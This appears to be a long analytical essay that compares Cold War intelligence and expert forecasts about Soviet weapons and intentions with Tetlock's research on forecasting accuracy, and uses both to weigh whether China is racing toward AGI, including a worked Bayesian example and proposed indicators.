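The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, mostly eminent scientists and chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States should pursue the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave an energetic American effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade, and said that if the Russians used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. The other two, Enrico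 Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The physicist Edward Teller led the scientists who wanted to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In a 1945 letter to Fermi, quoted in Galison and Bernstein's *In any light*, he had written that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". Weapons scientists were therefore on both sides, and they knew much the same physics.

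The State Department discussed the question on 3 November. According to the department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), Kennan feared that building the bomb without offering Moscow an alternative would mean "pushing the Russians against a closed door". Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested a pause of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary", during which the two countries would try to negotiate. On the merits of building the bomb, the participants fully agreed only that they had to assume the Russians were working on one too.

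Kennan opposed the bomb, and later recalled in *The Illusion of Nuclear Security* that he had expected it to lead to "increasing dangers and dilemmas" for everyone. Whether America could safely wait depended on how many atomic bombs it had and how powerful they were. Kennan knew Russia far better than Teller did, but he never knew or asked about either, according to the New York Review of Books.

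Truman ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The National Security Archive (2018) dates the first Soviet two-stage device, the design that allows much larger explosions, to late 1955. The committee was too doubtful that the Soviets would succeed soon.

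It was probably also too hopeful about Soviet restraint. Andrei Sakharov, the main Soviet designer, had joined a group working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as either a trick or stupidity, and would have carried on either way. Sakharov was a physicist without a seat in the Politburo, and nobody made the offer, so his account isn't proof. But it is better evidence than Kennan or the committee had, and it supports Teller and the officials who assumed that Moscow was already at work.

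The committee was wrong about Stalin, but its advice may still have been sound. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York argued that the United States could safely have held back on the hydrogen bomb even if Moscow did not. He thought America had so many atomic bombs, and was so far ahead in making them, that it could have started work on a hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test and still caught up in time. If York is right, the decision depended less on Soviet intentions than either side thought.

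### Bohlen, Nitze and NSC 68

When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, he also asked for a review of American strategy. The result was NSC 68, a top-secret paper of about 70 pages that called for a large military build-up. Its main author was Paul Nitze, a former Wall Street banker who had succeeded Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze took no particular interest in Russia's history or in what motivated its people. He wasn't a scientist either, though he had taught himself a lot about nuclear weapons.

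In NSC 68, Nitze and his team wrote that the Soviet Union was building up forces to support its "design for world domination" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*). Nitze had been more careful in a study that February. He didn't think Moscow was planning a surprise attack, but he thought it was more confident than before and more willing to use force in particular places, which could start a general war by accident. He named the Korean peninsula as one place where Moscow might test American resolve.

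Bohlen agreed that the Soviet Union was dangerous but disagreed with Nitze about its priorities. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a memorandum he wrote for a later review of NSC 68, he called it a heavily armed totalitarian state that was always trying to become stronger, and said nobody disputed this. But he thought Soviet leaders cared most about keeping their regime and the territory they already controlled, and would expand only where doing so didn't put either at risk. On his view, a stronger Soviet Union wouldn't necessarily be more reckless. Kennan sided with Bohlen and Acheson with Nitze, and according to *ISSA Proceedings 1998* (1998) they never resolved the dispute.

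North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Truman approved NSC 68 that September. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the invasion vindicated Nitze. Soviet documents partly support him. Stalin approved the invasion partly because he was "more confident of the Communist bloc's strength" after the bomb test, in the words of a Russian historian whom Burr quotes. This is close to what Nitze predicted in February. But Stalin had refused Kim Il-sung's earlier requests, agreed only when he thought the Americans would probably stay out, and kept Soviet ground troops out of the fighting. That caution fits Bohlen's account better than it fits a design for world domination.

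NSC 68 is also a poor guide to what Nitze privately believed, because he wrote it partly to win support for a bigger budget. He admitted in 1953 that the drafters had thought $50 billion a year was necessary but left the figure out because other officials would never have agreed to the paper with it included. The grand language about freedom and slavery was meant to persuade Congress and the public.

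### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. Air Force intelligence tended to give the highest figures and the Army and Navy the lowest. This matched their interests, since the Air Force would get most of the money for a response. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

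The missile gap didn't exist. After studying photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the Soviets had only a handful. The first Soviet missile was huge, slow to fuel and hard to hide, so Soviet leaders built very few and waited for a better design.

The engineers had been right that Soviet factories could make hundreds of missiles, but it was a mistake to treat that capacity as a plan to build them. Someone who distrusted Khrushchev's boasts had good reason to doubt that plan. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two Soviet specialists at the RAND Corporation, later showed how carefully he had worded his claims to make them sound stronger than they were. But they published this after satellites had settled the question, when the bluff was much easier to spot.

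### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending Cuba far more weapons than before. On 19 September the CIA's Board of National Estimates, led by the former Yale historian Sherman Kent, produced a quick assessment, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The board judged that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons. It said that putting nuclear missiles there would bring a considerable military advantage, but concluded that Moscow was unlikely to do so because it would break with Soviet practice and mean taking a far bigger risk than Moscow had taken before.

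The analysts had considered the possibility. *Telegram 77871 from McCone*, a cable of 18 September, notes that the draft discussed medium-range missiles in detail. According to Heitchue (2022), the analysts reasoned that Soviet leaders would be deterred because they would expect missiles in Cuba to outrage the American government and public. But the first missiles were already in Cuba when the estimate came out, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

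John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected as much since August. He was an engineer and businessman who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and had no special knowledge of the Soviet Union. He asked what the advanced anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba were meant to protect, and decided the most likely answer was nuclear missiles. He kept pressing the point by cable while on his honeymoon in France.

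McCone was right to disagree with the board, but his argument was weaker than the outcome suggests. An American-backed force had invaded Cuba the year before, so the Cubans had an obvious reason to want air defences even if they had no nuclear missiles to guard. McCone also reasoned from what a sensible commander would do with such equipment, which is close to mirror imaging.

The board relied on an incomplete record of Soviet behaviour. Archives opened after the Cold War showed that Moscow had already stationed nuclear missiles outside its borders once, briefly, in East Germany in 1959. But even a complete record of past behaviour couldn't have shown that Khrushchev was about to gamble.

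Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, defended his analysts by arguing that Khrushchev had made a serious mistake that they couldn't have been expected to predict. He had a point, since Khrushchev had to remove the missiles within weeks, but an estimate of what a leader will do has to allow for the leader's mistakes. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, reviewed Kent's defence and concluded that being aware of mental traps isn't enough to avoid them. The CIA's own collection of Kent's essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of American intelligence.

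### Team B

In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts write their own assessments of the Soviet strategic threat from the same secret evidence his analysts had. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the most famous panel, usually called Team B, which studied Soviet objectives. According to *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, the panel's other members included William Van Cleave, a professor, and General Daniel Graham, and Nitze was one of its advisers.

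Pipes and his colleagues on Team B accused the CIA of mirror imaging. In their report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), they argued that the CIA's analysts counted Soviet weapons carefully but relied on American ideas to explain them. Americans mostly thought that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and wanted weapons mainly for deterrence. Pipes argued that Soviet leaders, who had a different history and military tradition, were preparing to fight and win such a war.

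China specialists now make a similar complaint about Americans who attribute their own beliefs to Beijing, but they usually draw a more reassuring conclusion. A country's history may show that its leaders think differently from Americans, but not whether they are more or less dangerous.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later examined the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. It accepted that outside review was legitimate and some of the criticisms valid, but found that the panel on Soviet objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". The panel had also spent much of its time attacking old estimates when it was supposed to be writing new ones. Someone then leaked a one-sided version to the press.

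Team B's estimates of Soviet weapons were poor. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It found no evidence of a new kind of Soviet system for finding American submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Heuer warned that an analyst who reasons like this can't be proved wrong. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since the mid-1970s, so even the agency's own earlier figures had been too high.

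The result is more mixed on Soviet thinking. Pipes still defended the panel ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. The *Team B* entry in an online encyclopedia quotes a writer who says Russian sources have shown the panel to be "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". Soviet generals did plan to fight a nuclear war, and they never adopted the American theory that mutual vulnerability was desirable. But most of the former Soviet commanders and officials who spoke to American interviewers after the Cold War said the leadership had thought a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and had wanted to avoid one. Pipes seems to have been right about the military's plans and wrong to infer from them that the political leaders were confident of winning.

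The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. It praises the panel for warning against mirror imaging and against studying each weapons programme in isolation. Team B's criticisms of the CIA deserve this praise, though its own forecasts were not as good.

### The hidden biological weapons programme

Although the missile gap and Team B were cases of overestimating the Soviet Union, most outsiders underestimated its biological weapons programme. In 1972 Moscow signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded the programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

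In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence officials suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the United States to give up its biological weapons, examined the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. Anthrax does sometimes spread through meat, and he had no way to check the official account in Sverdlovsk.

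Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its size. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory. He published the findings in 1994, and they disproved the explanation he had once found plausible.

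Meselson did excellent science once he had good data, but until then he depended on the Soviet government, which was lying to him. Specialists on the Soviet Union who studied official texts were no better placed, because the government denied in those texts that the programme existed. Many Western experts also thought that germs made poor weapons. The United States had given them up in 1969 partly for that reason, so the experts had reason to suppose that Moscow had reached the same conclusion. On the Soviet side, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to America in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

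### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Expertise only partly explains these errors. People in different jobs also look at different evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied this in her 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder* and her book *Knowing the Adversary*, using about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: Britain's assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as relations worsened in the late 1970s, and the Reagan administration's view as the Cold War ended.

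She compared three explanations of how people judge an adversary's intentions:

- They look at its military capabilities, so a build-up makes them more suspicious.
- They look at costly behaviour, such as withdrawing troops, which a hostile state would be unlikely to fake.
- They look at whatever their own expectations, feelings and work lead them to notice. She calls this "selective attention".

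Each explanation predicts that people will cite different evidence when they form or change a view. Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. In a *Princeton Alumni Weekly* Q&A, she said leaders rely heavily on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, and often ignore their own experts. Intelligence analysts concentrate on things like military capability. For example, Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did a lot to persuade him that Soviet aims had changed, while intelligence agencies were still counting Soviet weapons.

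Her finding fits several of the older cases. The CIA's physicists relied on ore reserves because they knew how to measure them, and the agencies inferred Soviet plans from how many missiles factories could make. But she set out to explain how people form judgments, not to show who judges best. Personal impressions helped Reagan with Gorbachev, but they misled British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain when he met Hitler in 1938.

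### Outcomes, and how far they apply to AI

| Case | What people judged at the time | What later emerged | Whose judgment held up better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | CIA scientists: most likely mid-1953. Groves: up to 20 years. Several physicists: about 1951 | Test in August 1949 | Physicists who respected their Soviet colleagues, though most were still late |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The advisory committee and Kennan hoped for restraint. Teller thought nobody could prevent the bomb | Soviet work was under way by 1948, with tests in 1953 and 1955 | Teller on Soviet intentions; possibly the committee on the risk of waiting |
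| NSC 68, 1950 | Nitze: Moscow would take more risks. Bohlen: it would put its own survival first | Stalin backed the invasion of South Korea but kept his ground troops out | Both, in part |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Possibly 500 Soviet missiles by about 1962 | A handful in 1961 | Army and Navy intelligence, whose estimates were lower |
| Cuba, 1962 | Kent's board: nuclear missiles unlikely. McCone: likely | Missiles were already arriving | McCone |
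| Team B, 1976 | Pipes: Moscow was preparing to win a nuclear war | War plans were real, but leaders feared such a war and the arms forecasts were too high | The CIA on weapons; Pipes on military planning |
| Biological weapons, 1972–92 | Many Western experts doubted there was a large programme | A huge secret programme | Intelligence officials who suspected a leak, and defectors |

Adding up the last column would be a poor way to decide which group did better. Scientists were on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate, and one of the most alarming accounts of Soviet aims came from a historian of Russia. Nitze and McCone, who had two of the better records on Soviet risk-taking, were neither Soviet specialists nor scientists. Some rows are mainly about what the Soviet Union could build, so they provide little evidence of who understood its leaders.

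Seven cases are too few for a reliable comparison, and these are famous mostly because somebody made a serious mistake. Correct forecasts are easier to forget. CIA analysts said year after year that Moscow wouldn't attack the West, and hardly anyone remembers because nothing happened. If historians had chosen cases at random, specialists who expected Soviet leaders to keep behaving as before would probably look much better than they do after the Cuban missile crisis.

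The Cold War questions were also easier for outsiders to settle than questions about AI. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test five days after the explosion. A laboratory can train a much better AI model without any visible sign. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or running chatbots.

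Gordin considers predicting the Soviet bomb in the 1940s a much easier task than predicting AGI, because forecasters had one rival to study and a weapon that the United States had already built. Everyone also agreed on what an atomic explosion was, whereas definitions of AGI vary. Even so, forecasters often failed to say whether they meant a first reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Many kept predicting a bomb in "five years" as the years passed, and though they seemed to agree, their reasons were quite different. He sees the same imprecision in AGI forecasts today, and similar problems with secrecy, though companies now hold the secrets instead of the military.

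China's AI capabilities are easier for Americans to follow than Stalin's bomb project was. Anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models and test them, usually within weeks of their release, whereas nobody in Washington could examine a Soviet reactor in 1948. But testing the models doesn't reveal what Xi expects AI to become.

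## How accurate each kind of expert is and how to combine them

A fairer test than the famous Cold War cases is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and score all of them, including the dull ones. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began doing this with political forecasts in the mid-1980s.

Tetlock's best-known study ran for almost 20 years. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions, according to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). Collins explains the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, participants divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. Tetlock scored them on calibration (whether things they called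 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time) and discrimination (how well they separated what happened from what didn't).

The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that things they were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time.

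Some knowledge clearly helps forecasters, since Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. But Gardner and Tetlock think that knowing more than an attentive reader of a good news magazine adds little. A technologist who follows Chinese politics closely might therefore predict Beijing's next move about as well as a China specialist, but one who doesn't follow it lacks this reason for confidence.

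Tetlock found that style of thinking mattered more than qualifications. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59 per cent as much as they should have, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. Both camps in the China debate could include hedgehogs, who might infer a race solely from the power of AGI or rule one out solely because the Party likes control.

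### Specialists inside and outside their fields

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts forecasting in their own fields "struggled to out-perform trespassers from other fields". They also had trouble beating forecasts based on past frequencies when they predicted changes of policy. This is discouraging for China specialists, because whether Beijing will start a race to AGI is a question about a change of policy. But most of them predict that Beijing will carry on much as before, which is also what a forecast based on past frequencies would predict.

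Specialists did much better on one subject, the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022. He and his colleagues scored the forecasts using the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread averaged 0.034, and the other participants averaged 0.057.

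The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders, and specialists scored about the same as the others (0.097 and 0.092). The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the article's commentators, suggests that nuclear proliferation has fairly regular causes that a specialist can learn, whereas borders change for too many local reasons.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock et al., 2023) discusses another explanation, from Etel Solingen. She suspects that the non-specialists inferred a country's plans from its enemies and its abilities, so they expected a country with a hostile nuclear neighbour and good engineers to build a bomb. Specialists also considered domestic politics and foreign pressure, which had kept many capable countries from building one. The argument that China must be racing to AGI relies on the same kind of inference the non-specialists made.

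The forecasts partly fit her explanation. The non-specialists gave South Korea a 10 per cent chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years and Saudi Arabia 14 per cent, while the specialists gave them 5 and 6 per cent. But the non-specialists also gave lower chances to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers. They gave Pakistan 51 per cent, while the specialists gave it 71. This looks like what people would forecast if they knew less and stayed closer to the middle, whatever theory they held.

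The comparison is also based on very few people. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists, as were 11 of the 34 in 1997. Most of the forecasters rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour. A proliferation specialist has studied both the weapon and the governments that might want it, so neither a typical technologist nor a typical China specialist is a close match.

### How well each group has forecast AI

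*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. The participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another.

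By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across those 38, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. On the AI questions, however, the experts' forecasts were closer to what happened. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

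| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were still surprised, but less so. It's also possible that people who know a technology well tend to expect too much of it, and that in AI this bias happened to help. The tournament's experts did worse than the superforecasters on green hydrogen, for example. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

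Later checks of AI forecasts agree with the tournament's results. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he was partly assessing his own forecasts, but he judged his own numbers to have been too low.

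Superforecasters have since largely caught up with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which both groups forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier survey from the same project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of helping to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This fits the pattern of experts expecting slower progress than occurred, though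 a single early success doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast.

Technologists have therefore earned some extra trust about how fast AI will improve, but not about what Xi thinks of AI. They haven't even earned it about AI's long-term dangers, since the more accurate short-term forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't lean towards any particular view of those dangers.

### The missing score on China

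China specialists have no comparable record on AI. There seem to be no published, scored forecasts about Chinese AI policy, let alone about what the leadership intends. Among the nearest examples, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on whether Microsoft would announce that it was closing or moving its AI research lab in China by the end of 2024. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard, which would be evidence of capability, not intent.

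Forecasts about intentions are hard to score because nobody publishes the answer, so forecasters have to predict visible acts instead. Tournaments are also poorly suited to momentous questions that resolve slowly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that participants get feedback slowly and that good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

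Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but not by a statistically significant margin. Someone could now ask AI forecasters hundreds of questions about Chinese ministries and chip purchases, and score the answers a year later.

### A worked example

Until such scores exist, each group can supply the part of the calculation it knows best. The numbers in this example are invented.

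Suppose again that an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that China's leadership is racing to AGI, or odds of 0.25. The analyst now considers that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, and that there is no visible sign of the state pooling compute. For each fact, as before, the analyst multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing it if China is racing, divided by the probability of seeing it if China is not.

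| Step | Odds of a race | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 20% |
| The phrase in the plan | 0.25 × 0.95/0.80 = 0.297 | 22.9% |
| No pooling, ignoring chip shortages | 0.297 × 0.30/0.90 = 0.099 | 9% |
| No pooling, allowing for chip shortages | 0.297 × 0.60/0.90 = 0.198 | 16.5% |

China specialists supply the estimates of how likely the phrase is to appear. They know that a five-year plan names many technologies, including distant ones, so they think the phrase would be 80 per cent likely even without a race. A technologist who didn't know this might guess 30 per cent, in which case the phrase would raise the probability of a race from 20 to 44 per cent.

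Technologists correct the figures for pooling. The analyst first assumes that a racing government would probably have pooled its chips by now, and so gives only a 30 per cent chance of seeing no sign of pooling if China is racing. A technologist points out that a chip shortage would make pooling hard even for a racing government. The analyst raises the 30 per cent to 60, which raises the estimated probability that China is racing from 9 to 16.5 per cent. One could object that a shortage also gives a government more reason to pool its chips. A compromise of 45 per cent puts the probability at about 13 per cent.

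The multiplication assumes that the two facts are independent once we know whether China is racing. Among governments that are racing, those that put general AI in their plans must be just as likely to pool compute visibly as those that don't, and the same must hold among governments that aren't racing. This is only roughly true, since a secretive government might leave out the phrase and also hide the chips. Counting the same evidence repeatedly would be a worse mistake. If officials repeat the plan's phrase in a speech and a newspaper then explains it, an analyst who treats the plan, the speech and the article as three independent facts will go from 20 per cent to about 30, though the speech and the article add almost nothing.

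Another way to combine experts is to average their answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual one. But Tetlock and colleagues explain that averaging works best when people have the same information and make random errors with it. China specialists and technologists know different things. If the technologists are right about chips, the 9 per cent figure rests on a mistake, and there is no reason to average it with 16.5 per cent, because the result would still include half of the error.

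The starting point affects the answer more than either fact does, so two people could agree about all the evidence in the table and still disagree about whether China is racing to AGI. With the correction for chips, someone who starts at 40 per cent ends at about 35, and someone who starts at 5 ends at 4.

The example also covers only whether China is racing now, while many technologists worry that it will start later. Small yearly risks add up faster than people tend to expect. If Beijing has a 5 per cent chance of starting a race each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it starts within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and the chance within ten years is about 40 per cent.

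### When to act on a small probability

Whether 9 or 16.5 per cent is high enough to act on depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that China is racing, *F* the harm to America of racing needlessly, and *M* the harm of missing a real race. The expected harm from error is (1 − *p*)*F* if America acts as though China is racing, and *pM* if it doesn't. Acting is better when *pM* is larger, which means when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

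If missing a real race would be nine times as bad as racing needlessly, then *F* = 1 and *M* = 9, and the threshold is 10 per cent. One of the analyst's two answers is above this threshold and the other is below it, so in this example a technologist's knowledge of chips changes the recommended policy, even though China is probably not racing under either answer.

How bad each mistake would be is at least as uncertain as the probability of a race. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate for good might set *M* at 99, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. Someone who thinks losing the lead would be no worse than racing needlessly would set both values at 1 and wait until a race was more likely than not. Technologists and China specialists can therefore agree on how likely Beijing is to be racing and still want opposite policies.

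The harm from acting needlessly also depends on the action. Better security at American laboratories is worth having even if China isn't racing, so a small probability that China is racing is enough to justify it. A crash programme that skips safety tests could do great harm if it proved unnecessary, so justifying it takes a much higher probability.

People who fear one mistake more than the other are tempted to adjust their probability estimates. Some of Tetlock's experts defended their wrong forecasts as "the right mistake", saying it was better to be safe than sorry. When he adjusted the scores to allow for this, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

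Accurate forecasts make it easier to choose a threshold that catches most real cases without raising many false alarms. According to Tetlock and colleagues, a government that had acted whenever the proliferation specialists gave a country at least a 30 per cent chance of going nuclear within five years would have caught 82 per cent of the real cases, with false alarms in only 4 per cent of the others. Nobody knows yet whether forecasts of a Chinese race to AGI are nearly as accurate.

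### Could an American race start a Chinese one?

America's actions could change *p*, but the simple rule treats *p* as independent of what America does. China's leaders watch America, and an American race could persuade them that AGI is near, or that they must not let America have it first. Gardner and Tetlock say more generally that people are hard to predict partly because they keep adapting to one another's predictions.

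This changes the rule. Let *p*₀ be the probability that China races if America holds back, and *p*₁ the probability if America races. Let *R* be the cost to America of a race that both countries run, and let *M* now be the extra cost, on top of *R*, of missing such a race. America should then race only if

*p*₀*M* > (1 − *p*₁)*F* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*R*.

The last term is the expected loss from provoking a race that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If America's choice doesn't affect China, then *p*₁ equals *p*₀, the term is zero, and the rule is the same as before.

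If *p*₀ is 16.5 per cent, *F* = 1, *M* = 9 and *R* = 5, the left side is about 1.49. If an American race has no effect on Beijing, the right side is about 0.84 and America should race. If it raises the chance of a Chinese race, *p*₁, to 40 per cent, the right side is about 1.78 and America should hold back. The two sides are equal when *p*₁ is about 33 per cent, so on these numbers racing is not worthwhile if it would double the chance that China races too.

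Leaving out *R* perversely makes provocation count in favour of racing, because the more likely America is to provoke China into a race, the less likely America's own race is to turn out needless. An official could start a race, watch China join in and conclude that the original fear was correct. A forecaster who had predicted the Chinese race would also score well, even if the forecast had helped cause it.

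An American race might also make a Chinese one less likely. Beijing could decide it had no hope of winning and choose to follow at lower cost or to negotiate. Then *p*₁ would be lower than *p*₀, and the case for racing would be stronger than the simple rule suggests. China specialists are better placed than technologists to judge how the leadership would react, but they have no scored record on this either. AI forecasters may not help much yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how one event would affect the chance of another, among the unsolved problems.

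### Indicators to agree on in advance

In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric. Neither had said beforehand how much weight they would give such a statement, so each could weigh it to suit their own position.

Gardner and Tetlock go further than Heuer and Jervis, and would like rival camps to agree in advance on what evidence would settle a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

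China specialists and technologists could do the same with the following indicators, each with a deadline of the end of 2027.

| Indicator | If it happens | Best placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The State Council or the Party's Central Committee sets a date for achieving general AI and defines it as human-level or better | Strong evidence of a race | China specialists |
| Xi says in a published speech that he expects human-level AI within a few years | Evidence that he believes AGI is near, though not that he is racing | China specialists |
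| The Party ties senior officials' promotion to progress on general AI | Evidence of an organised effort | China specialists |
| The state assigns at least 100,000 advanced AI chips to one frontier training project | Strong evidence of a race | Technologists on whether the chips can train one model; China specialists on who gave the order |
| Beijing lifts its own limits on imports of foreign AI chips | Some evidence of urgency | Both, since the limits protect Chinese chipmakers |
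| Leading labs move most of their compute from serving customers to frontier research | Evidence about the companies, and about the state only if it ordered the change | Technologists |
| Beijing enforces limits on automated AI research that slow its best labs | Evidence against a race | Technologists on whether the labs slow down; China specialists on whether officials enforce the limits |

Tetlock and colleagues recommend that forecasting questions pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer them without asking what they mean. "China gets serious about AGI" fails this test. Even a question about "advanced AI chips" would need a list of chip models, and the China specialists and AI technologists would have to agree on which reports of a secret project to believe.

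The camps should also write down how likely each indicator is if China is racing and if it isn't. If both camps think Beijing is very unlikely to publish a dated target for AGI by 2027 even during a race, the absence of one will teach them almost nothing. They would learn more from an indicator that a race would change a lot within the year, such as how Beijing divides its scarce chips. Writing the numbers down also guards against faulty memory. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.
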